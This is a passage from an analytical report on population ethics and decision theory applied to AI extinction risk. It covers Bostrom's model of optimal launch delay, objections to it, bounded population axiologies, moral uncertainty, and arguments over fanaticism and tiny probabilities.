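Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable, and if it is very slow, too many people die before waiting reduces the risk much.

Bostrom then adds discounting, better quality of life after the launch, and aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. The next table applies his formulas to a 50% initial risk that falls by 5% a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

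| Assumptions | Best delay, years | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 9 | 32% |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 15 | 23% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 6 | 37% |
| People are moderately averse to risk | 9 | 31% |

Discounting favours waiting in this case because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries much more than that of the next few decades. If life after the launch would be good enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

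The delays are probably too short because of how Bostrom models death. A constant rate of 1/40 implies 200 million deaths in the first year, about three times the actual number, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If their remaining lifetimes were instead spread evenly between zero and 80 years, the average would still be 40. But the best delay in the first row would rise from 9 years to about 16, and the risk at launch would fall to 22%. (Bostrom does not report this case.)

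He expects safety work to progress fastest once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He advises developers to reach that stage quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some scenarios, it is worth speeding up development to reach that stage sooner. In his model of safety tests, developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails.

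The best delay is shorter if people who are old, sick or poor get priority, because they have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. It would be longer if effective anti-ageing treatments came from another source, since fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could push development into less cooperative countries or become a permanent ban, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

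Bostrom explicitly leaves aside the impersonal perspective, which counts possible future generations. In his new model, when the risk is already low, cutting it by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months. *Astronomical Waste*, which counts those generations, puts the figure at more than ten million years.

Safety research that causes no delay is still very valuable to living people. If developers are going to launch superintelligence anyway and success means 1,400 years of life, each percentage-point cut in the risk adds 14 years to the average person's life expectancy. If only the 40 years they already expect were at stake, the gain would be 0.4 years. A 3% discount rate shrinks this 35-fold difference to less than twofold, but the gain is still larger when 1,400 years are at stake. Someone who counts only living people can therefore favour large safety budgets while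 opposing long pauses.

### Objections to Bostrom's analysis

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!*. Bostrom states that he is only adopting a person-affecting perspective. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may still act on. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the one that includes future generations. Häggström also thinks that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

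Bostrom has answered similar complaints in online discussion. He thinks the person-affecting view's implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth. On who should decide, he says that a patient makes the final choice about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not resolve the point about consent, because a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, while a surgical patient risks only their own.

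Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 7.8 billion people so that the other 240 million could live for 1,400 years. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, since the 240 million survivors could have descendants.

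Bostrom replied that the simple model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out many important factors. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to distinguish the two cases, but the life-expectancy calculation does not include them. The objection also applies to the later models, which in the example above still allow a launch at a 32% risk of killing everyone.

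The calculations also leave out much of what living people care about. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier launch to save their parents. But many people also want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. Critics point out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answers that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave later generations with debt. He is right that most governments budget little for the distant future, but that doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether humanity survives.

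Even modest concern makes a large difference in his model. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy for the sake of later generations. They could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

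## Can the value of adding people be made to level off?

The total view counts every new life in full, while person-affecting views give no weight to creating happy people. Population axiologies between these two can make each new life add less value as the population grows, or count a life as a gain only if it reaches some standard. If such a rule kept the far-future term modest, an analyst could treat extinction as a great loss without asking living people to give up nearly everything to prevent it.

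### The rules and one example

Let n be the number of people who ever live and A their average lifetime wellbeing, where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad. The total view ranks outcomes by V = n × A. The main alternatives are these:

- **Average utilitarianism** uses V = A, so numbers matter only through their effect on the average.
- **Critical-level utilitarianism**, defended by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, uses V = n × (A − c). A new life is a gain only if its wellbeing is above the critical level c.
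- **Number-dampened views** use V = A × g(n), where g grows more slowly than the population. One example is the square root of n.
- **Variable-value views**, from the philosopher Thomas Hurka and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, use the same formula with a ceiling on g. They resemble the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large.
- **Rank-discounted utilitarianism**, from the economists Asheim and Zuber, lines people up from the worst off to the best off and uses V = βw₁ + β²w₂ + β³w₃ + …, where w₁ is the wellbeing of the worst-off person and β is slightly below 1. Each person counts a little less than the one before.

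Suppose 8 billion people are alive, each with a lifetime wellbeing of 10. A catastrophe at the end of their lives would prevent 10^16 future lives, which is Bostrom's figure for a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. Those future lives would have a wellbeing of either 20 or 2.

The two middle columns of the table give the far-future term under each rule. The unit is the value of raising every living person's wellbeing by one in a world where no one is born later. The last column shows how much of their wellbeing living people should give up to cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, if future lives would have a wellbeing of 20. All the figures are calculated for this example.

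| Rule | Future lives at 20 | Future lives at 2 | Wellbeing to give up, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | +25 million | +2.5 million | all |
| Critical level of 5 | +19 million | −3.8 million | all |
| Number-dampened, square root of n | +22,000 | +2,200 | all |
| Variable-value, ceiling of 10 billion | +35 | −5.5 | 3.9 |
| Rank-discounted, weights adding up to 10 billion | +16 | −6.4 | 0.02 |
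| Average | +10 | −8 | 1.1 |

The average, variable-value and rank-discounted rules bound the far-future term. Raising the future population from 10^16 to 10^24 would barely change the term under these rules, but would multiply it by 100 million under the total view and by 10,000 under the square-root rule. If future lives are good, a critical level only shrinks the term. If they are mediocre, it makes the term an enormous loss, while the three bounded rules make it a small loss.

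Bounding the far-future term does not always protect living people from large sacrifices. On the average view, the term is worth only ten units, yet living people should give up about a tenth of their wellbeing to cut extinction risk from 1% to 0.9%. If humanity survives, they will be fewer than one in a million of all the people who ever live, so their sacrifice will hardly change the average. It lowers the average substantially only if extinction happens anyway. The expected gain is 0.1% × 10 and the expected loss is 0.9% × the sacrifice, so the two are equal at a sacrifice of about 1.1 units. By the same reasoning, living people should give up nearly all ten units to halve a risk of 1 in 10,000.

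The rank-discounted rule avoids this because living people would be the worst off in a world with a better future. They rank first whether or not later generations exist, so their sacrifice counts just as much. It is the only rule in the table that keeps the sacrifice small.

### Objections to each rule

The total view implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. In the example, 10^18 lives at a wellbeing of 1 would be better than 10^16 at 20. The square-root rule has the same implication, but under it the larger population would be better only if it had more than 4 × 10^18 lives at 1.

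A positive critical level avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to a sadistic one. With c at 5, a population of 10^16 people at a welfare level of 2 scores −3 × 10^16, while a population of 10^14 people in torment at −100 scores about −10^16. The rule therefore ranks 100 trillion tormented people above a larger population whose lives are all worth living.

The average view can also favour adding miserable people over adding people whose lives are worth living. Adding 8 billion people at welfare level 2 to the present 8 billion lowers the average from 10 to 6, but adding 100 million at −100 lowers it only to 8.6. The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people who died long ago. Parfit objected that whether to have a child cannot depend on research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Variable-value views share both problems when the population is large.

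Rank-discounting gives different weights to equally good lives. A life that would add a lot of value to a small population adds almost nothing to a large one. With the weights used in the table, a benefit to the 100-billionth person in the ranking counts for about 1/22,000 as much as the same benefit to the first. Concern for the worst off justifies some difference in weight, but the rule also gives less weight to people who are equally well off just because there are many of them.

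Better formulas will not remove every objection. In the survey article *Population axiology* (2017), Greaves explains that philosophers have drawn up several lists of plausible requirements and proved that no theory can meet all the requirements on any of them. A simple version of the argument, which comes from Parfit and Ng, takes three steps:

1. Start with a million people at 100 and add 999 million at 1. Nobody is worse off and the new lives are worth living, so the result seems no worse.
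2. Now put everyone at 1.1. Total wellbeing rises slightly and the inequality disappears, so this seems better.
3. It follows that a billion people at 1.1 are better than a million at 100. Repeating the steps leads to the repugnant conclusion.

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in the argument or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. When the population is large enough, the first step fails under every alternative in the table. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved impossibility theorems from weaker requirements, which makes it harder to escape the problem by giving up one questionable principle. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, say that avoiding the repugnant conclusion leads either to formal problems, such as circular rankings, or to results like the sadistic ones above.

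The theorems show that every rule has some unacceptable implications, so one such implication is not enough to dismiss a rule. If an analyst adopts a bounded rule to protect living people, it is fair to ask them to accept its other results too. The theorems do not support the total view over its rivals or show that the far-future term must be unlimited.

### Long-dead animals and distant civilisations

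The example left out everyone who has already lived. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that including them can bring back the very large numbers. They call the people and animals whose wellbeing is the same whatever we choose the background population. Suppose it contains Z individuals with an average wellbeing of c. Adding m others with an average of x changes the overall average by

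m × (x − c) / (m + Z)

If Z is far larger than m, the denominator is nearly the same for every option. The average view then ranks options by m × (x − c), which is the critical-level formula with c equal to the average wellbeing of the background. Its far-future term therefore grows in proportion to the number of future people. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable-value views. They also show that several egalitarian theories come to behave like a sum in which each life counts separately.

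To gauge the size of the background, they estimate that at least 100 billion wild mammals were alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out, and that at least a tenth of them died each year. Over 66 million years that comes to 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. Most small animals die young, so their average lifetime wellbeing is probably close to zero, and possibly below it. If it is zero, the average view's figures in the table rise from +10 to about +25 million and from −8 to about +2.5 million, the same as on the total view.

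Tarsney and Thomas work through a similar case, with 10^10 people now at a wellbeing of 1, 10^17 future people at 2, and a 50% risk of catastrophe. They calculate the rate at which present wellbeing should be exchanged for lower risk. On the average view, the rate is 2 with no background population, about 4,000 with a background population of 10^13, and about 20 million with a background population of 10^20. The critical-level view gives almost exactly the same rate as the last of these.

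One reply is that a mouse should count for less than a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of 1/50, which would leave a background of about 10^16. If animals count in proportion to their lifespan and the number of neurons in their cortex, the background falls to about 10^13. In the example, that still raises the average view's far-future term from 10 units to about 25,000. Counting only humans lowers the term further, to about 200 if the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had an average wellbeing of 5.

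An analyst could also ignore the past and average only over people who live from now on. This suits public agencies, which do not claim to rank whole histories of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas object that it gives up the aim of making the world better, and that it can lead officials with identical values to work against each other. In their example, one official chooses whether to create a person at welfare level 0, who will die before the next official decides, or a person at −1, who will live later. Her successor then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. If the person at 0 has already died, the successor creates the one person at 6, because that gives the higher average from then on. If the person at −1 is alive, three people at 5 give the higher average. The first official wants three people at 5, so she creates the person at −1 to ensure that her successor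 chooses them. Both officials would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

Advance agreements could prevent some of these conflicts, so the example is not decisive. But the average view has a problem even if we ignore the past. In the last column of the table, which assumes no background, living people still had to give up a tenth of their wellbeing.

A large background population makes the far-future term large again, but whether that term is positive or negative depends on facts that nobody knows. Tarsney and Thomas point out that the universe is at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach, so distant civilisations might greatly outnumber both past animals and our descendants. If the average wellbeing in those civilisations were 30, the average view would treat adding 10^16 future humans with a wellbeing of 20 as a loss of 12.5 million units. It is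 much stranger for the value of our future to depend on distant civilisations than on ancient Egyptians, and this seems a better reason to reject the average view than to change spending on preventing extinction.

Geometric rank-discounting, the version in the table, does not become additive. If all the past animals rank below people, they hold the same lowest ranks in every outcome, and the far-future term stays at 16 units. But one more unit for the worst-off mouse then counts for vastly more than one more for any person. Tarsney and Thomas also derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. If enough extremely happy beings already exist, adding one excellent life just below their level can do harm that no number of even better lives could make up for. They call this result crazy. The conclusion disappears if the weights fall towards a positive minimum instead of zero, but the rule then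 comes to behave like the total view.

### Acting without knowing which rule is right

Since every rule has serious problems, a careful analyst will not be certain of any of them. Greaves and Ord examine maximising expected moral value as a way to act under this uncertainty. The analyst multiplies the value that each theory gives to an option by the probability that the theory is true, then adds the results. Greaves and Ord show that as the number of possible future people grows, the total view comes to determine which option ranks highest, however unlikely the analyst thinks that view is. This happens because the stakes on the total view grow without limit, while the stakes on the average, variable-value and person-affecting views stay bounded.

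They illustrate this with a population of 7 billion people per century, expected to last a million years. Living people can give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The future gain is 7 × 10^13 lives × 1/100,000, or 700 million lives, and the sacrifice is equivalent to 7 million lives. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. An analyst should approve the sacrifice even with 98% confidence in the person-affecting view and 2% in the total view. For a programme to settle 100,000 planets, the corresponding ratio is 100 million.

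The method needs a common scale for theories that measure different things. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with 16 people at level 25. The average falls by 25 and the total rises by 200, so an analyst who gives the theories equal probability and adds the numbers will favour the larger population. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million leaves its ranking of outcomes unchanged, and the same analyst would then favour the smaller population.

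Greaves and Ord suggest matching the scales of different theories on cases where the theories agree. This works well for the total view and a person-affecting view, because both value a living person's wellbeing in the same way. It works badly for the average view. In the example, with future lives at 2 and past animals left out, one more unit for everyone alive raises the average by 1 if humanity dies out, but by less than a millionth if it survives. If an analyst matches the scales in the world where humanity dies out, the average view's loss is 8 units and the total view's gain is 2.5 million, so the total view prevails as long as its probability is above about 1 in 300,000. Matching them in the world where humanity survives makes the loss 10 million units, four times the gain. The average view provides no basis for choosing which world to use. Greaves and Ord do not consider this case,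 and their result requires a scale that does not change with the size of the population.

There are other ways to handle moral uncertainty:

- **Follow the most probable theory.** This prevents a view with 2% probability from taking over. But if an analyst is spread across many theories, the favourite might have a probability of only 10%, and the other 90% might agree that its advice is terrible.
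- **Give every theory an equal say.** The analyst rescales each theory so that, for example, the gap between its best and worst options is the same. Greaves and Ord find that this makes it much harder for the total view to take over, though it still can on some versions.
- **Divide the budget.** Each theory controls a share of spending equal to its probability. The total view could then never demand more than its share, but this does not help when a decision cannot be divided, such as whether to allow a dangerous system to operate.

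The total view also has rivals with unbounded stakes. Weighting the total view and a critical-level view by their probabilities gives a single view whose critical level is the weighted average of theirs. If the total view and a critical level of 5 are equally probable, the combined level is 2.5, so a future of 10^16 lives at welfare level 2 is a loss of about 600,000 units. If the total view is four times as probable, the combined level is 1 and the same future is a large gain. The student thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal, 2019) adds that asymmetric views, which count only the miserable future lives, are also unbounded. If a fifth of future lives were as miserable as the rest were happy, the total view would favour survival only three times as strongly as an asymmetric view opposed it.

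Greaves and Ord admit that some readers will take their result as a reason to reject expected moral value, since nobody should set cats on fire because of a minute chance that doing so is wonderful. They answer that the total and critical-level views deserve a probability of at least about 1%, because the alternatives have serious problems, and that acting on a 1% chance is more like insuring a house than obeying a crank. This is a good argument for giving the far future some weight, but a much weaker one for letting the total view determine the whole budget, because that requires a common scale for comparing value across moral views, which may not exist.

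### Catastrophe policy under several rules

Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, apply some of these rules to climate policies that change the probability of an early extinction. Their model of the economy and climate includes this risk explicitly, so cutting emissions now reduces consumption but makes it more likely that later generations will exist. They rank the policies with a family of number-dampened rules, varying how much weight to give to large populations and how averse to be to inequality between generations.

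A stronger preference for large populations favours the most ambitious climate policy, as expected. So does low aversion to inequality, though the effect is sometimes reversed. Higher aversion reduces both the welfare lost from cutting present consumption and the value of lowering the risk of extinction, and either effect can be larger. The working-paper version, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (2020), reports that the risk of extinction affects the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage does.

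In later work in the same line, the preference for large populations matters less. In *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), the optimal amount of carbon to emit falls as this preference rises, but the preference has almost no effect when aversion to inequality is extremely high or low. A 2019 conference version, Mejean's *When opposites attract*, explains that strong aversion to inequality also favours strict policy, because weak policy would leave a small and relatively poor population.

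That agreement may not hold for AI. Climate change can make later generations poorer as well as fewer, so concern for the poor and concern for human survival favour the same policy. An AI catastrophe might kill everyone when the world is richer than ever, and avoiding it might require giving up growth that would have helped the poor.

For AI, Growiec and Prettner have taken a step towards the same kind of comparison. *The Paradox of Doom*, which discusses AI as one source of extinction risk, includes a setting that runs from average to total utilitarianism, but they do not use it to calculate a safety budget. The setting is the exponent θ in their yearly discount factor:

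(1 − M) × (1 + n)^θ

Here M is again the extinction hazard, n is the population growth rate, and θ runs from 0 (average) to 1 (total). This θ is not the curvature of utility in the earlier models. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and the hazard is 0.5%. If wellbeing per person stays constant, the value of the future is infinite at θ = 1, about 27,000 years of present welfare at θ = 0.5, and 200 years at θ = 0.

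When the population is stable, θ has no effect, because the model averages wellbeing within each year and then adds up the years. A million-year future still counts for 10,000 times as much as a century-long one. Leigh's formula also limits the value of a crowded future but not of a long one. To make the value of a long future level off, an analyst has to average or dampen across everyone who ever lives, and the result then depends on how the analyst treats people and animals who died long ago.

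## Should tiny chances of vast payoffs be capped or ignored?

Someone can accept that future people count in full and still refuse to spend a fortune on a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them. Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a payoff, however tiny, is better than any certain modest good if the payoff is vast enough. Whether the case for reducing AI risk relies on fanaticism depends on who is spending the money.

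### How small the chances are

A government programme that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing it. That is ten times the 1-in-10,000 risk of death that people pay to remove in the standard example of the value of a statistical life (VSL). The programme saves eight million living people in expectation, so its supporters don't need a vast payoff to offset a tiny probability. Counting 100 trillion future people as well raises the expected number of lives saved to about 100 billion.

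If a donor gives $10,000, the gift cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. It saves 0.8 living people in expectation, compared with 2.5 if the donor buys mosquito nets. If 100 trillion future people are counted, the gift saves 10,000 lives in expectation, far more than the nets, even though there is a 99.99999999% chance that it prevents nothing.

Some published claims involve far smaller chances. Russell (2023) notes in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that, on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives.

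Tiny probabilities can also enter a government's analysis through the population estimate. If the far-future term comes mostly from a 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way, the programme has only a 1-in-10-million chance of securing that future. A government can leave such scenarios out and still have a strong case, but the donor has no case without counting some very unlikely benefit.

### Three unpalatable options

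Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to reject fanaticism. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. The nth ticket gives

10^n years with probability 0.999^n

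Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10^21 times, and almost certainly dies that night. There are three ways to respond:

- **Accept the last ticket.** This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
- **Refuse a swap somewhere.** They call this timidity. At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
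- **Deny transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside the third option, which is to give up transitivity. Without transitivity, an analyst can't turn a series of comparisons into the ranking that a budget requires.

Timidity has odd results even when no probability is tiny. Suppose a timid official has a plan with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and thinks that a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number would be no better. A colleague changes the plan in 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in the same 99 of every 100 successful cases, and saves one person fewer in the remaining one. Every step looks like a clear improvement. But after the last step, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody, so the official must say it is no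 better than the original.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that fanaticism is easier to believe than its denial. His central case is a choice between preventing one death from malaria for $2,000 and funding research into positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day run infinitely many happy minds. Most people would choose to prevent the death even if they accepted some chance that the research would succeed. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people treated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a harmless one.

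Wilkinson also presents a dilemma. Suppose that a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of people, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If such a chance could still be better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying the numbers of people saved by 1,000 changes the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If it could not, and the same holds for any certain benefit however small, then there must be two almost equal probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than a trivial payoff at the higher one. He finds both results absurd, but someone who thinks that large numbers should change our attitude to risk could accept the first.

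Beckstead and Thomas make another argument, about events that nobody can affect. Suppose one programme has a 9.9% chance of creating a vast number of happy lives, and another has a 0.1% chance of creating 1,000. The first is plainly better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy contains 1,000 happy people in exactly those cases where the first programme would succeed. If we count everyone, the first programme gives a 9.9% chance of a vast population, and the second gives a 10% chance of 1,000 people. The timid official must then say that the first is no longer better, because of people whom neither programme affects.

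Russell's reply is that the principle behind this argument also causes trouble for fanatics. The principle is separability: adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. His proof uses the St Petersburg game, which creates two lives with a probability of 1/2, four with a probability of 1/4, eight with a probability of 1/8, and so on without limit. A simple version, which Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, sets out, has four steps:

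1. Toss a coin. Option H plays the game if it lands heads and creates nobody if it lands tails. Option T does the reverse. The two are equally good.
2. Suppose that a distant galaxy has its own copy of H, which depends on the same coin and gives the same results.
3. With H here as well, there is a 1/2 chance of no lives, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on.
4. With T here, exactly one of the two places plays the game. There is a 1/2 chance of two lives, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on.

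T is now better than H, because it replaces a 1/2 chance of no lives with a 1/2 chance of two and changes nothing else. So the distant galaxy affected the ranking. Wilkinson accepts that his argument fails as first stated but thinks a more careful version works. Russell agrees that restricted forms of separability, combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere, support fanaticism. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he calls every consistent view "very strange".

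The proof needs a game with no largest prize, so it matters less to an analyst who is sure that the number of future people has an upper limit. A more practical objection to fanaticism comes from Beckstead and Thomas, who show that anyone who prefers a tiny chance of a vast finite payoff to any certain good should also prefer a tiny chance of an infinite payoff. Fanaticism is therefore a poor basis for any ordinary budget, including a very large one for AI safety, because a consistent fanatic might spend nothing on AI safety and put the whole budget into positronium or some religious wager.

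### Capping utility

One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on utility, the quantity that a decision-maker averages over possible outcomes. Let N be the number of future people and B the ceiling:

U(N) = B × N / (N + B)

When N is small, U is close to N. As N grows, U approaches B but never reaches it. The formula resembles a variable-value axiology, but an analyst can use it to limit how much risk is worth taking to get a larger population, while still holding that the goodness of a larger population has no limit.

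The table sets B at 80 billion, ten times the present population. It assumes, as Greaves and MacAskill do, that spending $100 cuts the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, and it includes the 0.008 living people this saves in expectation.

| Future people | Capped utility | Lives per $100, no cap | Lives per $100, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 8.9 billion | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 1 trillion | 74 billion | 1 | 0.082 |
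| 100 trillion | 79.9 billion | 100 | 0.088 |
| 10^24 | 80 billion | 1 trillion | 0.088 |

With a cap, raising the estimate of future people from 100 trillion to 10^24 makes almost no difference. The cap also limits the effect of unlikely scenarios, because the analyst applies it before multiplying by the probability. A 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives without a cap, but at most eight million with one.

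The level of the cap then determines the result. Mosquito nets save 0.025 lives per $100, so AI safety spending is better than nets only if the cap is above about 17 billion people. In Jones's equation, with all ten years of cost counted, a far-future term worth eight billion people justifies spending 5% of national income a year, while one worth 80 billion justifies 27%. Nobody has a good argument for a particular cap, so an analyst who chooses one is mostly deciding how much living people should give up.

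A cap also brings back the problem of unaffected events. If the 100 billion people who have already lived count towards N, they use up more than half of an 80-billion ceiling and leave at most 36 billion for everyone in the future. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that the past was good too. A policy that helps everyone there adds almost nothing, because total value is already near the ceiling. The cap could rank that policy below a long shot that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true, since total value would then be further below the ceiling.

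Capping the value of good outcomes suggests also capping how bad an outcome can count as being, which is harder to accept. With a similar cap, a future in which a quadrillion people suffered would count as hardly worse than one in which a trillion did. An analyst could cap only the value of good outcomes, but unlikely, terrible futures could then dominate the analysis.

### Ignoring small probabilities

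The other modification is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nick Smith, one of two recent defenders Wilkinson discusses, argues that people have limited time and can't calculate exact probabilities, so a rule of choice must tolerate small errors, including treating a chance close to zero as zero. Wilkinson answers that if we may ignore a chance of ε because it is close to zero, the same tolerance lets us ignore 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually a chance of any size. Smith prefers a threshold that varies from case to case, which doesn't rule out fanaticism.

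Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over many repeated gambles, but we live only once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a win at one-in-a-trillion odds. Wilkinson replies that the argument is weaker in ethics, because ethics is concerned with how the world goes, and many people's gambles add up. This reply works for malaria nets, since a thousand donations save hundreds of lives, but less well for extinction, because humanity can't average its results over many worlds.

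A threshold also needs a rule for dividing up the possibilities. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number and pays that many dollars. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result is so improbable that a threshold applied to each result separately would discard them all.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is 5% and an analyst ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000, a threshold proposed by the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon. The analyst counts the risk when treating the catastrophe as one event, but ignores all of it when listing a separate catastrophe for each day of the century, because each then has a probability of about 1 in 700,000. The philosopher Petra Kosonen makes this objection in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. Barrington (2022), in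 *Deontological decision theory*, concludes that any rule for ignoring improbable states depends on how people divide them up.

A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests pooling similar outcomes before applying the threshold. That handles the daily catastrophes, since they all end in extinction. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more exact method, tail discounting, which takes three steps:

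1. Rank the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best.
2. Set aside the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, and the best, also up to ε.
3. Compare options by the average value of what remains, and use the discarded outcomes only to break ties.

Tail discounting limits the far-future term less than one might expect. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it removes very little of a 5% extinction risk. The donor's gift still counts almost in full, because the method discounts outcomes according to their own probability, not the donor's chance of changing them. It does remove the most speculative futures, such as a one-in-a-million chance of settling the galaxy. But a 0.1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for a billion years keeps nine-tenths of its weight and is worth 90 trillion lives. (These figures are this report's own calculations.) A threshold high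 enough to exclude that future would also exclude many risks that sensible governments guard against.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, likewise concludes that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. A critic could instead apply the threshold to the chance that an act makes a difference. The donor's 1-in-10-billion chance then counts for nothing, but the result depends on how the critic groups the acts. On the same figures, a billion dollars has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If the threshold is one in a million, that chance counts when one foundation spends the billion, but not when 100,000 donors give $10,000 each. The work would get no money if all those donors followed the rule.

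Kosonen's work therefore also considers what people do collectively. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar point about seat belts. A belt is very unlikely to save anyone's life on a single trip, but wearing one makes sense as a policy for a lifetime of driving, so it doesn't commit anybody to chasing every tiny chance. Treating AI safety donors as a group seems right when they fund a shared body of research, but it doesn't help justify a project that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success and will remain the only one of its kind.

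Tail discounting also gives awkward results near its threshold. It ranks a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. Beckstead and Thomas add that a long shot barely above the threshold is hardly less objectionable than one barely below it.

### Rules that give more weight to bad outcomes

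Many people dislike risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists aversion to it among four major challenges to maximising expected utility. The best-known alternative is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. For an option with two possible results, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better result and r reduces its weight. With r(p) = p², a 50% chance of the better result counts as 25%. This does not prevent fanaticism. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize now has a weight of only 10^−24, but a large enough prize still outweighs any certain good.

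Richard Pettigrew argued in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction* (2022) that a risk-averse longtermist may have to prefer extinction, because a long future could contain enormous misery. In the earlier example, survival has a 55% chance of leading to 100 trillion good lives and a 45% chance of leading to 100 trillion equally bad ones. The expected value is positive, but with r(p) = p² the risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.3025 × 200, or about −40 trillion, so certain extinction, at zero, is better. Survival is better only if the chance of the good future is above about 71%.

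Real programmes change the risk only slightly, which makes the results less dramatic. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5%. With the same 55% to 45% odds of a good future over a bad one, a small cut in that risk is still worth about 60% of its expected value under this rule. At 51% to 49%, the cut becomes a loss, though its expected value is still positive. If the future is certain to be good, the rule nearly doubles the value of the cut. Risk aversion therefore magnifies doubts about whether the future will be good, and an analyst who has few such doubts can use it to support more safety spending.

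In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a less demanding rule, which requires people only to avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Because everyone is very uncertain how much value the rest of the universe contains, many ordinary gambles with higher expected value dominate their alternatives, but gambles that depend on minute chances of extreme payoffs do not. The donor would then be free to choose either the nets or AI safety, which fits most people's intuitions better than a duty to choose the long shot.

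### Weitzman's dismal theorem

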